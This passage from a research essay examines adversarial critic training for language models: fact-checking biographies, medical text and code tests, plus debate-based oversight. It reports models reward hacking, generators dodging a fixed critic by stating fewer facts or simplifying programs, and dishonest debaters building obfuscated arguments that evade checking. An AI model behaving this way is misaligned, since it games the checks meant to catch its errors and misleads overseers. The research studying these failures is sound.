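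A critic that always picked a wrong fact would succeed whenever there was one to find, before or after training, so its advantage over a random lookup grows from a factor of about three to about nine. Four random lookups, matching the number of proposals per biography in this experiment, would find at least one error more than 80% of the time before training and less than 40% of the time afterwards. If only one of 27 facts were wrong, a random search would need 14 lookups on average to find it. If a program failed on one input in a million, random testing would need about a million runs to find a failure.

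### When a weaker critic teaches more

Real critics fall between random and perfect. A critic that picks facts at random gives the generator an average reward equal to the share of facts in the biography that are correct. This share is the FactScore, so one random lookup estimates the same quantity as thirty lookups, but with more noise. A perfect critic gives a reward of 1 to a faultless biography and 0 to any other. Better targeting therefore changes what the generator is trained to maximize, as well as the amount of checking needed.

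A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose a biography has $g$ correct facts and $b$ wrong ones, and the critic is $w$ times as likely to pick any given wrong fact as any given correct one. The generator's average reward is then

$$\frac{g}{g + w\,b}$$

When $w = 1$, the critic is random, and as $w$ grows, it approaches the perfect critic. The table applies the model to Qwen3-8B's averages, assuming that each fact is wrong independently and with the same probability. A prompt is usable if its ten biographies include at least one that passes a single check and one that fails, since DPO needs both.

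| Critic | Average reward, before training | Average reward, after training | Usable prompts, before | Usable prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ($w = 1$) | 0.65 | 0.89 | 99% | 69% |
| $w = 3$ | 0.39 | 0.74 | 99% | 95% |
| Perfect | below 0.001 | 0.04 | below 0.1% | 33% |

Before training, a perfect critic would fail almost every biography, and the generator would have nothing to learn from. Errors cluster because the model is much more accurate about some people than others, so faultless biographies would be more common than the table suggests. But with an average of 12 errors per biography, they would still be rare.

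The reward formula supports the same conclusion. If fact $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless biography is the product of all the $p_i$. Improving one fact raises that chance at a rate equal to the product of the other probabilities. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the same rule for its groups of criteria. At the untrained model's accuracy, this rate, which is the perfect critic's, is less than one in a million. A random critic rewards the improvement at a rate of 1 in 34.5, however many other facts are wrong. At the trained model's accuracy, the rates are about 0.045 for the perfect critic and 0.037 for the random one. By this measure, the perfect critic becomes better for training only at about the point where Wu and colleagues' training ended.

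Two biographies form a usable pair most often when about half of all biographies pass. With Qwen3-8B's averages, that requires a $w$ of about 2 before training and about 8 afterwards, so the ideal critic gets sharper as the generator improves. In this model, $w$ affects how often usable pairs arise but not how reliable they are. If one biography has 6 wrong facts out of 34 and another has 12 out of 34, the better one is preferred in 72% of their usable pairs at any $w$, because $w$ multiplies both biographies' odds of failing by the same factor.

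The critics Wu and colleagues trained were far from perfect. Late in training with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the validator still found a fault on about 40% of the checks the trained critic proposed. The finished generator's test biographies averaged 21.6 correct facts and 4.8 wrong ones, so checking a random fact would have found an error 18% of the time. These two rates put $w$ at roughly 3, although they probably come from biographies of different people.

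A critic's weakness is not an advantage in itself, however. In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B's FactScore fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641. Wu and colleagues attribute this to an untrained critic whose objections were often trivial or wrong. The drop is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the untrained critic was worse than a random one, which names real claims and should still help on average.

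Other experiments have shown the same trade-off. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its groups of criteria into one that had to be met in full, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Even so, the score on physicians' criteria was unchanged, and coverage of the rubrics fell only from 35.0 to 33.5. Li et al. (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found that training an agent against a worst-case adversary makes good behaviour harder to reach, and that adjusting the adversary's strength helps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to pick the most informative criteria when a developer can't check them all. Because the method picks from an existing rubric, it can't find a fault that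 the rubric leaves out.

### What one check leaves out

The all-or-nothing reward ignores the number of faults, but with an imperfect critic, answers with more faults fail more often. With $w = 3$ and 27 facts, a biography with one wrong fact passes 90% of the time, and one with ten wrong facts passes 36% of the time. This still ignores how serious the faults are. Yu and colleagues account for severity by marking some criteria as essential, which in effect applies the all-or-nothing rule to a shorter list. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets no reward, and any other answer gets a weighted sum.

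A generator can also avoid failure by saying less, since each claim it drops is one fewer that could be wrong. The product over an empty list is 1, so a blank biography would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues ask for a fixed number of sentences, but a sentence can still carry fewer facts, and the generator did cut facts when they trained it against a frozen critic. With a trained critic, Qwen3-8B's biographies also shrank, from 34.5 facts to 27.4, but the number of correct facts rose, so most of what disappeared was false.

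A developer could add criteria for what an output must include. Those criteria and a rule against false claims each cover what the other misses. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a standard rubric reward raised the share of satisfied criteria by 15.0 percentage points where the criteria required something to be present, but lowered it by 3.2 points where they required something to be absent.

Rare but serious faults are harder to handle. In the derivation, the "worst" criterion is any criterion with a verdict of 0, and the critic earns the same reward for a wrong date as for a dangerous dose of medicine. If a date has a 60% chance of being wrong and a dose has a 5% chance, the critic earns twelve times as much on average by objecting to the date. A developer could give a larger reward for serious faults, but in this case the reward for the dose would have to be more than twelve times the reward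 for the date. In theory, the critic moves on to rarer faults once the generator stops making the common ones. But Qwen3-8B still made about three errors per biography at the end of training, so the critic never ran out of common faults.

### Flaws that no single check exposes

Some flaws are real but too complicated for a validator to confirm in one step. A proposal called debate deals with these by adding steps. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a version in *AI safety via debate* in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing for their answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Their example question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line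 of argument instead of listing everything in favour of either place. If both sides choose their best moves, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the others.

Wu and colleagues' game is a debate with two moves. The generator needs an output $a$ for which every criterion $c$ gives $R(s,a,c)=1$, and the critic needs one criterion that gives 0. Irving and colleagues show that longer debates can settle harder questions. If the players are perfect and the number of moves grows moderately with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time.

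In a small experiment, a judge had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% on its own and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels. Well-chosen evidence made up for most of the missing image, but the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance. The liar did much better without this rule.

In a debate, as with a critic, refuting one point is enough to win. Irving and colleagues recognise that this rule works badly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because an opponent can refute one piece without weakening the conclusion. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. An argument can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe meeting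 this problem in debates between people and adding a separate question about which answer the claims support better. A critic could propose a similar criterion about a whole biography, but a lookup couldn't settle whether the biography met it.

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick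 to work, because the two arguments look so different. But in their experiments with physics questions, dishonest debaters built flawed arguments that nobody could easily tell from honest ones.

Such obfuscated arguments break the condition that the critic can reach any violated criterion. The critic may even know that a violated criterion exists, but finding it would take far too much computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such an argument deserves trust only if random checks would expose a problem. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a hundred random checks would find it about 1% of the time. But if the conclusion could fail only when at least a tenth of the steps were wrong, a hundred checks would almost certainly find a wrong step whenever it failed.

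Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge. At each stage, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

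Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If this happens again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right. That estimator needs computation comparable to the prover's, as long as each step involves only a few claims. The current proof dates from July 2026, when the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem.

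With this protection, however, an honest prover can count on a reward only if its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

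When every part must hold, $\rho$ equals the number of parts, the highest value it can have. If exactly one of 27 facts is wrong and nobody knows which, each fact has less than a 4% chance of being the wrong one, yet the biography is certainly flawed. The rule that one violated criterion makes the whole output incorrect justifies using a single check, but hidden flaws also do the most damage under that rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game rejects fragile arguments whether they are right or wrong, because it can't distinguish them. For code, they have the system that wrote the program supply enough tests that the argument for its correctness still holds if any one test turns out to be unreliable.

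## Training the critic and the generator against each other

The max-min argument assumes a critic that always finds a violated criterion, but no such critic exists when training starts. Wu and colleagues start with an ordinary language model as the critic and train it alongside the generator. In each round, they generate new outputs, check a few claims in each one, and use the verdicts to update both models.

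### One round on biographies

The generator and the critic start as copies of the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues train them on 120 people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They prompt the generator to write an accurate and concise biography of four sentences in one version of the experiment and eight in the other. It writes $K = 10$ biographies of each person, so a round begins with 1,200 biographies.

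The critic reads each biography with its sentences numbered and writes its objection in the three-line format described earlier. It is prompted to rely on existing knowledge, and only the validator can look anything up. The prompt requires the critic to identify exactly one faulty sentence, so it cannot report that a biography is fine.

The prompt's worked example about Einstein teaches a preference for errors that are easier to verify. The text gets his birthplace wrong and also says he won the Nobel Prize for discovering the photoelectric effect. Heinrich Hertz discovered the effect, and Einstein won for the law that governs it. The expected answer is the birthplace error.

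The critic makes $N = 4$ proposals per biography, or 4,800 in a round, and the validator confirms or rejects each one. Each biography then needs a single pass or fail label before it can enter a pair. Wu and colleagues describe two rules for assigning it. In their pseudocode, the label comes from one proposal. In their explanation of the settings, a preferred biography passes all its checks and a rejected one fails at least one. The call totals in their main results are all multiples of 4,800, so under either rule the label seems to come from the same four proposals that train the critic, with no extra check.

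Suppose three of the ten biographies of Wadud pass and seven fail. Pairing each passing biography with each failing one gives up to 21 pairs. DPO then updates the generator with the loss given earlier, averaged over people and pairs, using the passing biography as $a^+$ and the failing one as $a^-$. At the start of a round, the generator and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has equal weight in the update. As a pair's passing biography becomes more likely relative to the failing one, that pair's weight decreases.

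This loss uses the probability of the whole biography. If the mosque claim is the confirmed fault, training lowers the probability of all eight sentences, including the true ones. The critic identified the faulty sentence, but the generator's update doesn't use that information. The generator can still learn to avoid false claims, because over thousands of pairs they appear more often in failing biographies. Ordinary true sentences appear in both passing and failing biographies, so their effects roughly cancel out.

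The critic learns from pairs of its own proposals about the same biography. A confirmed violation serves as the preferred proposal $c^+$, and one that the validator rejected serves as the dispreferred proposal $c^-$. The loss has the same form, with the critic in place of the generator and proposals in place of biographies:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_c(c^+|s,a)}{\pi_{c,\text{ref}}(c^+|s,a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_c(c^-|s,a)}{\pi_{c,\text{ref}}(c^-|s,a)}\right)\right]$$

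For the Wadud biography, $c^+$ could be the claim about the mosque and $c^-$ the claim that she is a theologian. Because both proposals concern the same text, the critic learns which claim to question and gets no credit for being given a biography whose faults are easy to find. If all four proposals succeed or all four fail, there is no pair. A faultless biography should therefore never produce a pair, so the critic has fewer biographies to learn from as the generator writes more faultless ones.

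Each updated model becomes the reference copy for the next round. The reference only keeps a model close to its state at the start of that round, so the model can still move far from its original state over many rounds. The critic's pairs come from biographies that the generator wrote before its latest update, so the critic is always one update behind the generator.

### How many biographies and how many proposals

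Larger values of $K$ and $N$ give the two models more varied material, but each additional proposal requires another check. The two values also have opposing effects when a biography must pass every check to count as preferred, because fewer biographies pass as the number of proposals grows.

Late in training, the validator rejected about 60% of the trained critic's proposals. The table is based on the assumption that a biography passes each check independently with probability 0.6, so it passes all four with probability 0.13.

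| $K$ | $N$ | Checks per person | People with both a pass and a fail | Biographies that give the critic a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 99% | none |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 99% | 48% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 75% | 84% |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 16% | 98% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 50% | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 94% | 84% |

The critic can't learn from a single proposal because it has nothing to compare it with. With eight proposals, almost every biography fails at least one check, and most people drop out of the generator's training. Writing more biographies brings them back but doubles the number of checks. Ten biographies per person and four proposals per biography is a reasonable compromise on these assumptions. If the generator's label came from only one proposal, the number of proposals, $N$, would matter only for the critic.

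The real shares will differ because the four proposals come from the same critic reading the same text, so they often repeat each other. A repeated proposal adds no information, which Wu and colleagues give as one reason to keep $N$ small. They took $K = 10$ from the exhaustive method they compare against, and chose a moderately large $N$ because biographies contain many kinds of claim and the dataset has few people. They report no runs with other values.

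### One confirmed fault among several

In the Wadud example, the untrained critic objected to the first sentence and the trained critic to the sixth. The untrained critic denied that Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. She is prominent, but the objection had merit because Georgetown University's *Meet the Scholar* dates her move to Indonesia to 2018, and *About amina wadud*, on her own website, lists Indonesia as her permanent residence. A validator that found this on Wikipedia would have confirmed the objection.

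The objection's main weakness is that it combines several questions. The trained critic's claim concerns one event, and its reason gives the correct venue. This is an improvement, though one example can't show how typical it is. The critic did not get better at following the prompt's eight-word limit on the wrong claim, which ran to 12 words before training and 15 afterwards.

Both critics missed the false Durham professorship in the fourth sentence. Scripps College's *Amina Wadud* lists posts in Virginia and Malaysia, and Wadud's website and Georgetown University add posts in California and Indonesia, but none of the three sources mentions Durham.

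So the biography has at least two false sentences, and a third if "based in the United States" refers to the present. The one confirmed fault gives it a reward of 0 either way. If the critic had picked the sentence about her advocacy of women's rights, the biography would have passed that check despite its errors.

Four proposals can expose more than one fault only if they differ. A critic that picked at random from three faulty sentences each time would expose 2.4 of them on average, while one that always picked the sentence about the mosque would expose one. Training rewards both critics equally because it scores each proposal separately, with no bonus for finding a new fault. Counting confirmed proposals is therefore a poor way to count errors. To evaluate the finished generators, Wu and colleagues used FactScore again, which checks every claim.

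### Results on biographies

The test used 50 people who were not among the 120. Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two alternatives. FactTune-FS checks every fact in every biography and ranks biographies with a larger share of correct facts higher. ArmoRM is a ready-made reward model that scores the whole text without looking anything up. All three methods used several rounds of DPO.

| Generator and length | FactScore before training | ArmoRM | FactTune-FS | RLAC | Calls, FactTune-FS | Calls, RLAC |
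|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | 0.610 | 0.626 | 0.754 | 0.776 | 214,911 | 57,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 341,657 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.786 | 0.796 | 168,735 | 38,400 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | 0.653 | 0.723 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 438,949 | 76,800 |

RLAC scores highest in every row and uses roughly a quarter to a seventh of the validator calls that exhaustive checking needs. For each model, the reduction is larger for the longer biographies, as expected, since exhaustive checking covers every fact while RLAC always checks four.

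The comparison with ArmoRM is the least informative, because ArmoRM scores general quality. In four-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, training with ArmoRM raised the average number of correct facts from 10.1 to 14.5 and the number of wrong ones from 6.4 to 8.7. Wu and colleagues found that this training moved the generator far from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy, which they call reward hacking. That may be right, but the biographies could also have improved in ways that FactScore doesn't measure. A reward model trained on verdicts about facts would have been a stronger baseline.

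RLAC's main rival is FactTune-FS, which checks exhaustively, and RLAC's advantage over it is smaller than it appears from the scores. In eight-sentence biographies written with Qwen3-8B, RLAC averaged 24.3 correct facts and 3.0 wrong ones, against 25.1 and 3.8 for FactTune-FS. RLAC's generator therefore made about 0.8 fewer errors per biography, but it also stated about 0.8 fewer correct facts.

Most of these figures come from single runs. For Qwen3-4B with eight sentences, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds:

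| Measure | Before training | ArmoRM | FactTune-FS | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 19.03 ± 0.41 | 22.51 ± 1.00 | 21.67 ± 0.79 | 21.45 ± 0.31 |
| Wrong facts | 12.05 ± 0.19 | 9.39 ± 0.58 | 5.66 ± 0.48 | 4.37 ± 0.48 |
| FactScore | 0.616 ± 0.006 | 0.705 ± 0.013 | 0.793 ± 0.017 | 0.831 ± 0.016 |
| Validator calls | none | none | 402,781 ± 52,264 | 70,667 ± 20,072 |

The gap of 0.038 between RLAC and FactTune-FS is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is borderline statistically significant with three runs each. The smaller gap of 0.022 for Qwen3-8B comes from one run, so on its own it could be chance. The evidence that RLAC at least matches exhaustive checking is stronger, because RLAC did better in all four settings.

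The number of rounds is another source of uncertainty. At 4,800 calls a round, the four RLAC runs in the main comparison lasted between 8 and 16 rounds, and the repeated runs also varied in length. Wu and colleagues divided their 170 people into training and test groups, with no third group for deciding when to stop. If they used test scores to decide, all the trained methods' scores would be somewhat too high.

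This experiment also uses FactScore's single-fact verifier to supply the verdicts during training and the full tool to measure the result. If the verifier tends to accept some kind of false claim, RLAC and FactTune-FS can both learn to make such claims, and the test will count them as correct. No human readers checked the biographies. This weakens the comparison with ArmoRM more than the comparison between RLAC and FactTune-FS, which share the verifier.

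Verdicts about 120 people can't have taught the generator where some other person was born. It must have learned something more general, probably to state the facts it can reliably produce and leave out those it would have to guess. But the number of correct facts still rose, so the generator also added some, apparently ones it could already produce before this training.

Qwen3-8B's FactScore improved slowly. After the small early dip, it took 14 rounds, or about 67,000 calls, to reach 0.84, and was 0.889 two rounds later. Wu and colleagues report that FactTune-FS needed about 368,000 calls to reach 0.84. If the untrained critic caused the dip, a developer could probably avoid it by training the critic for a round or two before letting its proposals affect the generator.

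### Medical text and another model family

To test whether the method works outside biographies, Wu and colleagues sampled 170 common medical conditions from Wikipedia, again using 120 for training and 50 for testing. Qwen3-4B wrote eight sentences about each condition.

| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 3.38 | 0.909 | none |
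| ArmoRM | 35.1 | 2.36 | 0.937 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 34.2 | 1.99 | 0.945 | 524,329 |
| RLAC | 35.2 | 1.67 | 0.955 | 76,800 |

Here RLAC's answers contain, on average, one more correct fact and about a third of an error less than those from exhaustive checking. RLAC also makes half as many errors as the untrained model. The result again comes from one run, and the differences are small because the model was already accurate. ArmoRM, which uses no lookups, comes surprisingly close.

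The generator in this experiment trained on medical topics, so the result shows that the procedure works on a second kind of text, not that training on biographies makes a model more accurate about medicine. Wu and colleagues also repeated the biography experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different developer, and accuracy again rose with fewer calls than FactTune-FS.

### Costs outside the call count

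Each validator call checks one claim. For an eight-sentence biography, exhaustive checking makes about 30 calls and RLAC makes four, a reduction by a factor of about 7.5 in each round. The overall reduction for Qwen3-8B was smaller, a factor of 5.7, apparently because RLAC ran for more rounds. At about 36,000 calls a round, FactTune-FS's total corresponds to roughly 12 rounds, while RLAC ran for 16.

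The count leaves out the computation needed to run and train the critic, an 8-billion-parameter model the same size as the generator. Over 16 rounds, the critic read biographies and wrote 76,800 proposals, and DPO updated its weights. The validator also tested each proposal for entailment before looking anything up. Exhaustive checking involves uncounted computation too, since a language model must split each biography into facts, but it doesn't require training a second model. Wu and colleagues don't report total computing time for either method, so whether RLAC takes less overall remains unknown.

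Whether to train the critic to use fewer checks depends on how much time and compute each check takes. If each one requires a slow search or an expert's time, the number of checks is the right thing to minimize. If checks are fast and need little compute, the training could use more resources than it saves.

The comparison also omits a method that would take less compute. A developer could check four randomly chosen facts per biography and train the generator on those verdicts, without a critic. This would use exactly as many verification calls as RLAC. Without that baseline, the results can't separate the benefit of choosing checks well from the benefit of making fewer of them.

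### Freezing the critic

The closest substitute is an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained the generator but kept the critic fixed. The critic's updates are optional in the method's pseudocode. The generator was Qwen3-4B, writing eight sentences.

| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Proposals the validator rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | not applicable |
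| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 | about 81% |
| Trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | about 60% |

The frozen critic produced a FactScore 0.008 higher than the trained critic's. This difference means little because repeated runs vary by 0.016, and the trained critic's three-seed average, 0.831, is above the frozen critic's score. The accuracy results alone don't justify training the critic.

The generator whose critic was also trained stated 3.8 more correct facts per biography than the one whose critic was frozen. Repeated runs with a trained critic varied by only about 0.3. There was only one run with the frozen critic, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Both generators wrote eight sentences per biography, so the one with the frozen critic put fewer facts into each sentence, about 2.7 compared with 3.3.

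Wu and colleagues understate the frozen critic's result when they describe it as "over-precision rather than genuine improvement". The generator dropped about ten facts per biography, and roughly 8.3 of those were wrong. If it had dropped facts at random, fewer than four of the ten would have been wrong and the FactScore would have stayed near 0.619. Training with the frozen critic taught the generator to distinguish risky claims from safe ones, and its FactScore exceeded the 0.775 that exhaustive checking achieved on the same model. Their own table also contradicts their conclusion that the generator makes no meaningful gain in factual accuracy without an adapting critic.

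Which generator is better depends on how much a reader values completeness. The trained critic's generator adds 3.8 more correct facts than the frozen critic's, along with 1.1 more wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong fact does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct fact does good. Many editors would accept that trade for an encyclopedia entry, but few doctors would accept it for a summary of someone's drug allergies. Using the three-seed averages raises the threshold to about six, which strengthens the case for the trained critic.

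The rejection rates are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues think the frozen critic's rate rose quickly to 81% because the generator learned to evade the critic's fixed habits. For instance, a critic that always questions dates stops finding errors once the generator stops giving dates. The trained critic's rate rose more slowly and reached only about 60%, so it still found faults in about 40% of its attempts.

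Any critic also fails more often when the biographies are accurate. About 17.5% of the facts in the frozen critic's test biographies were wrong, and the critic found an error 19% of the time, so by the end it was doing hardly better than if it had picked claims at random. In the trained critic's test biographies, 18% of the facts were wrong, and that critic found an error 40% of the time. Since the two generators had similar error rates, accuracy alone can't explain why the trained critic found about twice as many faults.

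That leaves at least two explanations. The generator may have learned to avoid what the frozen critic most often targets, as Wu and colleagues believe. Or the trained critic may have become more competent. The validator also rejects claims that the biography doesn't contain, so part of that improvement could come from the critic learning to quote accurately, without getting any better at spotting errors.

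Running the trained critic on biographies written against the frozen one would help to separate the explanations. Many faults would show that errors remained that the frozen critic could not find, while few would mean that the biographies were hard to fault. Using a fresh copy of the untrained model would not help, because the frozen critic is already such a copy. Wu and colleagues do not report testing the trained critic this way. They give the 60% rejection rate for round 16, but the 48,000 calls behind the trained critic's scores amount to ten rounds, so the rejection rates and the scores may come from different runs.

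The experiment does not explain why the generator trained against the frozen critic wrote less, either. Saying less is a safe strategy when the critic can't object to omissions, and neither critic could. Perhaps dropping one kind of claim altogether helps the generator less when the critic is also being trained, since the critic will turn to another kind. Training the critic reduced the problem in this run, but the reward does not guarantee that it will do so in others.

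### Fixed and adapting critics elsewhere

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) compared an adapting critic with one they trained first and then froze. The critic writes advice on a draft, and the generator, Qwen3-8B, revises the draft. A language model scores whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The critic trains on this score with GRPO, and the generator then learns by DPO to prefer good revisions over the original drafts.

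On WritingBench, a writing benchmark, the generator scored 72.33 before training. Training with a fixed critic raised this to 75.96, and alternating critic and generator updates over three rounds raised it to 76.72. Updating the critic therefore accounts for at most 0.76 of the 4.39-point gain. However, when three students compared answers to 50 of the prompts, the majority preferred the generator trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the one trained with the fixed critic on five.

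Even the 0.76 may not come entirely from the critic. In the adapting version, the generator wrote new drafts and revisions in each round, after its latest update, whereas in the fixed version it trained once, on pairs that all came from the original generator. Fresh training data often helps whatever the source of the feedback, and Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed critic with fresh data in every round.

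Kim and colleagues did test pairing a generator with critics trained for other models. Critics tailored to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B's score to 74.62 and 75.08, compared with 75.96 for the critic tailored to Qwen3-8B itself. A mismatched critic is therefore still useful, but less so. Their generator has to carry out the critic's advice, so the advice must suit its abilities. That reason may not apply to biographies, because the generator in RLAC never sees what the critic wrote.

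*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) isolates the critic's effect more cleanly in its tests of ECHO, a system in which a critic diagnoses an AI agent's mistakes while the agent trains. Freezing the critic and changing nothing else lowered the agent's final performance. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on, but its progress slowed and the agent with the adapting critic overtook it. The researchers suggest that the agent's remaining mistakes became subtler as it improved, so the old diagnoses increasingly missed them. On WebShop, the agent has to buy the right product to succeed, so it can't raise its score by attempting less, unlike a generator of biographies, which can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

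## Test cases as criteria for code

A test case gives a program an input and states what the program should do with it. For example, "Given [3, 1, 2], the function must return [1, 2, 3]" is a criterion that a computer can check in a fraction of a second by running the program, without anyone having to interpret the wording or look anything up.

A test can still fail to match the requirement. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, divide a test into a setup, an input and an oracle, which decides whether the program behaved acceptably. In their example, a function must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. An oracle that checks only the returned list will pass a program that also rearranges the original. If the task doesn't specify an order for tied items, an oracle that requires a particular one will fail correct programs that order them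 differently.

Even a simple program has too many possible tests to list. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A function that accepts text of any length has infinitely many inputs. Programmers can sometimes prove that a particular program is correct, but no algorithm can decide whether a program is correct in every case. A method that trains on tests therefore has to use a selection of them.

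### RLAC on programming problems

Wu and colleagues applied RLAC to 2,000 problems drawn at random from the hard part of the AceCoder dataset, which has about 22,000 problems. The generator writes eight programs per problem, and the critic reads each program and proposes two test inputs. The validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution, which neither model sees. Wu and colleagues used two proposals instead of the four they used for biographies because the dataset is larger and running a test gives a definite result.

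The table compares RLAC with two methods that train on all 22,000 problems. One rewards programs for passing the dataset's fixed tests, and the other uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs. Each figure is the average of nine benchmark scores, and each score is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base |
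|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| Reward model | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Fixed tests | 55.9 | 52.3 |
| RLAC | 56.6 | 53.2 |

RLAC has the highest average for both models, but another method scored highest in all four comparisons on BigCodeBench-Instruct, which describes each task in a short instruction.

| Model | Benchmark | RLAC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | MBPP | 83.9 | 86.0 (reward model) |
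| Instruct | BigCodeBench-Instruct, full | 42.3 | 43.3 (fixed tests) |
| Instruct | BigCodeBench-Instruct, hard | 19.6 | 20.3 (no training) |
| Base | BigCodeBench-Instruct, full | 42.1 | 43.2 (fixed tests) |
| Base | BigCodeBench-Instruct, hard | 16.9 | 18.2 (fixed tests) |
| Base | LiveCodeBench | 28.7 | 28.7 (no training) |

RLAC's advantage over fixed tests is 0.7 points for one model and 0.9 for the other. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs for code, so a difference of this size could be due to chance. The result is more impressive given that RLAC used 9% of the problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the fixed-test method ran 7.86 million. Wu and colleagues give the number of tests little weight, because running a test takes far less time than looking up a fact.

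The comparison also changes several things at once. A run on the same 2,000 problems, with the same DPO updates but the dataset's own tests, would have shown how much the critic's choice of tests contributes. The run closest to a repeat used GPT-4o's reference solutions and averaged 56.5.

Wu and colleagues also trained the Instruct model against a frozen critic. The frozen critic's detection rate, the share of its tests that exposed a fault, fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and Wu and colleagues believe the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

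The effect on the programs is much less clear. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems, the generator scored 91.5% before training, 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. That is 150, 151 and 153 solved problems, so the trained critic's advantage over the frozen one is only two problems. The run with GPT-4o's reference solutions also scored 92.1%, although its critic was trained too. The detection rates are better evidence for training the critic. As with the biographies, the two generators ended up about equally good, so better programs are unlikely to explain why the frozen critic found fewer faults.

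### Separate models for code and tests

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to propose an input and predict the correct output, whereas RLAC's critic proposes only an input. The generator writes eight programs per problem. The critic receives the problem and one of the programs, then writes eight sets of five tests aimed at that program. Both models start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, but the critic is first trained on example tests. GRPO then trains the two together on 9,688 problems.

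One of the problems is to write a function that finds every unique set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. An early program passed all the dataset's tests and all the tests that the critic wrote before training. But given the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and the target 0, it returns the triplet [−2, 1, 1] twice, because it doesn't skip repeated numbers. After training, the critic proposed this input and several others with many repeated numbers. Six of its eight published tests for the problem would catch the bug.

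The system checks each test by running a known correct solution on its input. It discards a test if the solution crashes or if the test repeats another in the set. If the critic predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the correct one and still uses the test to score the program, but counts the test as invalid when scoring the critic.

The critic's reward combines validity with difficulty:

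$$R = \alpha\, v + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

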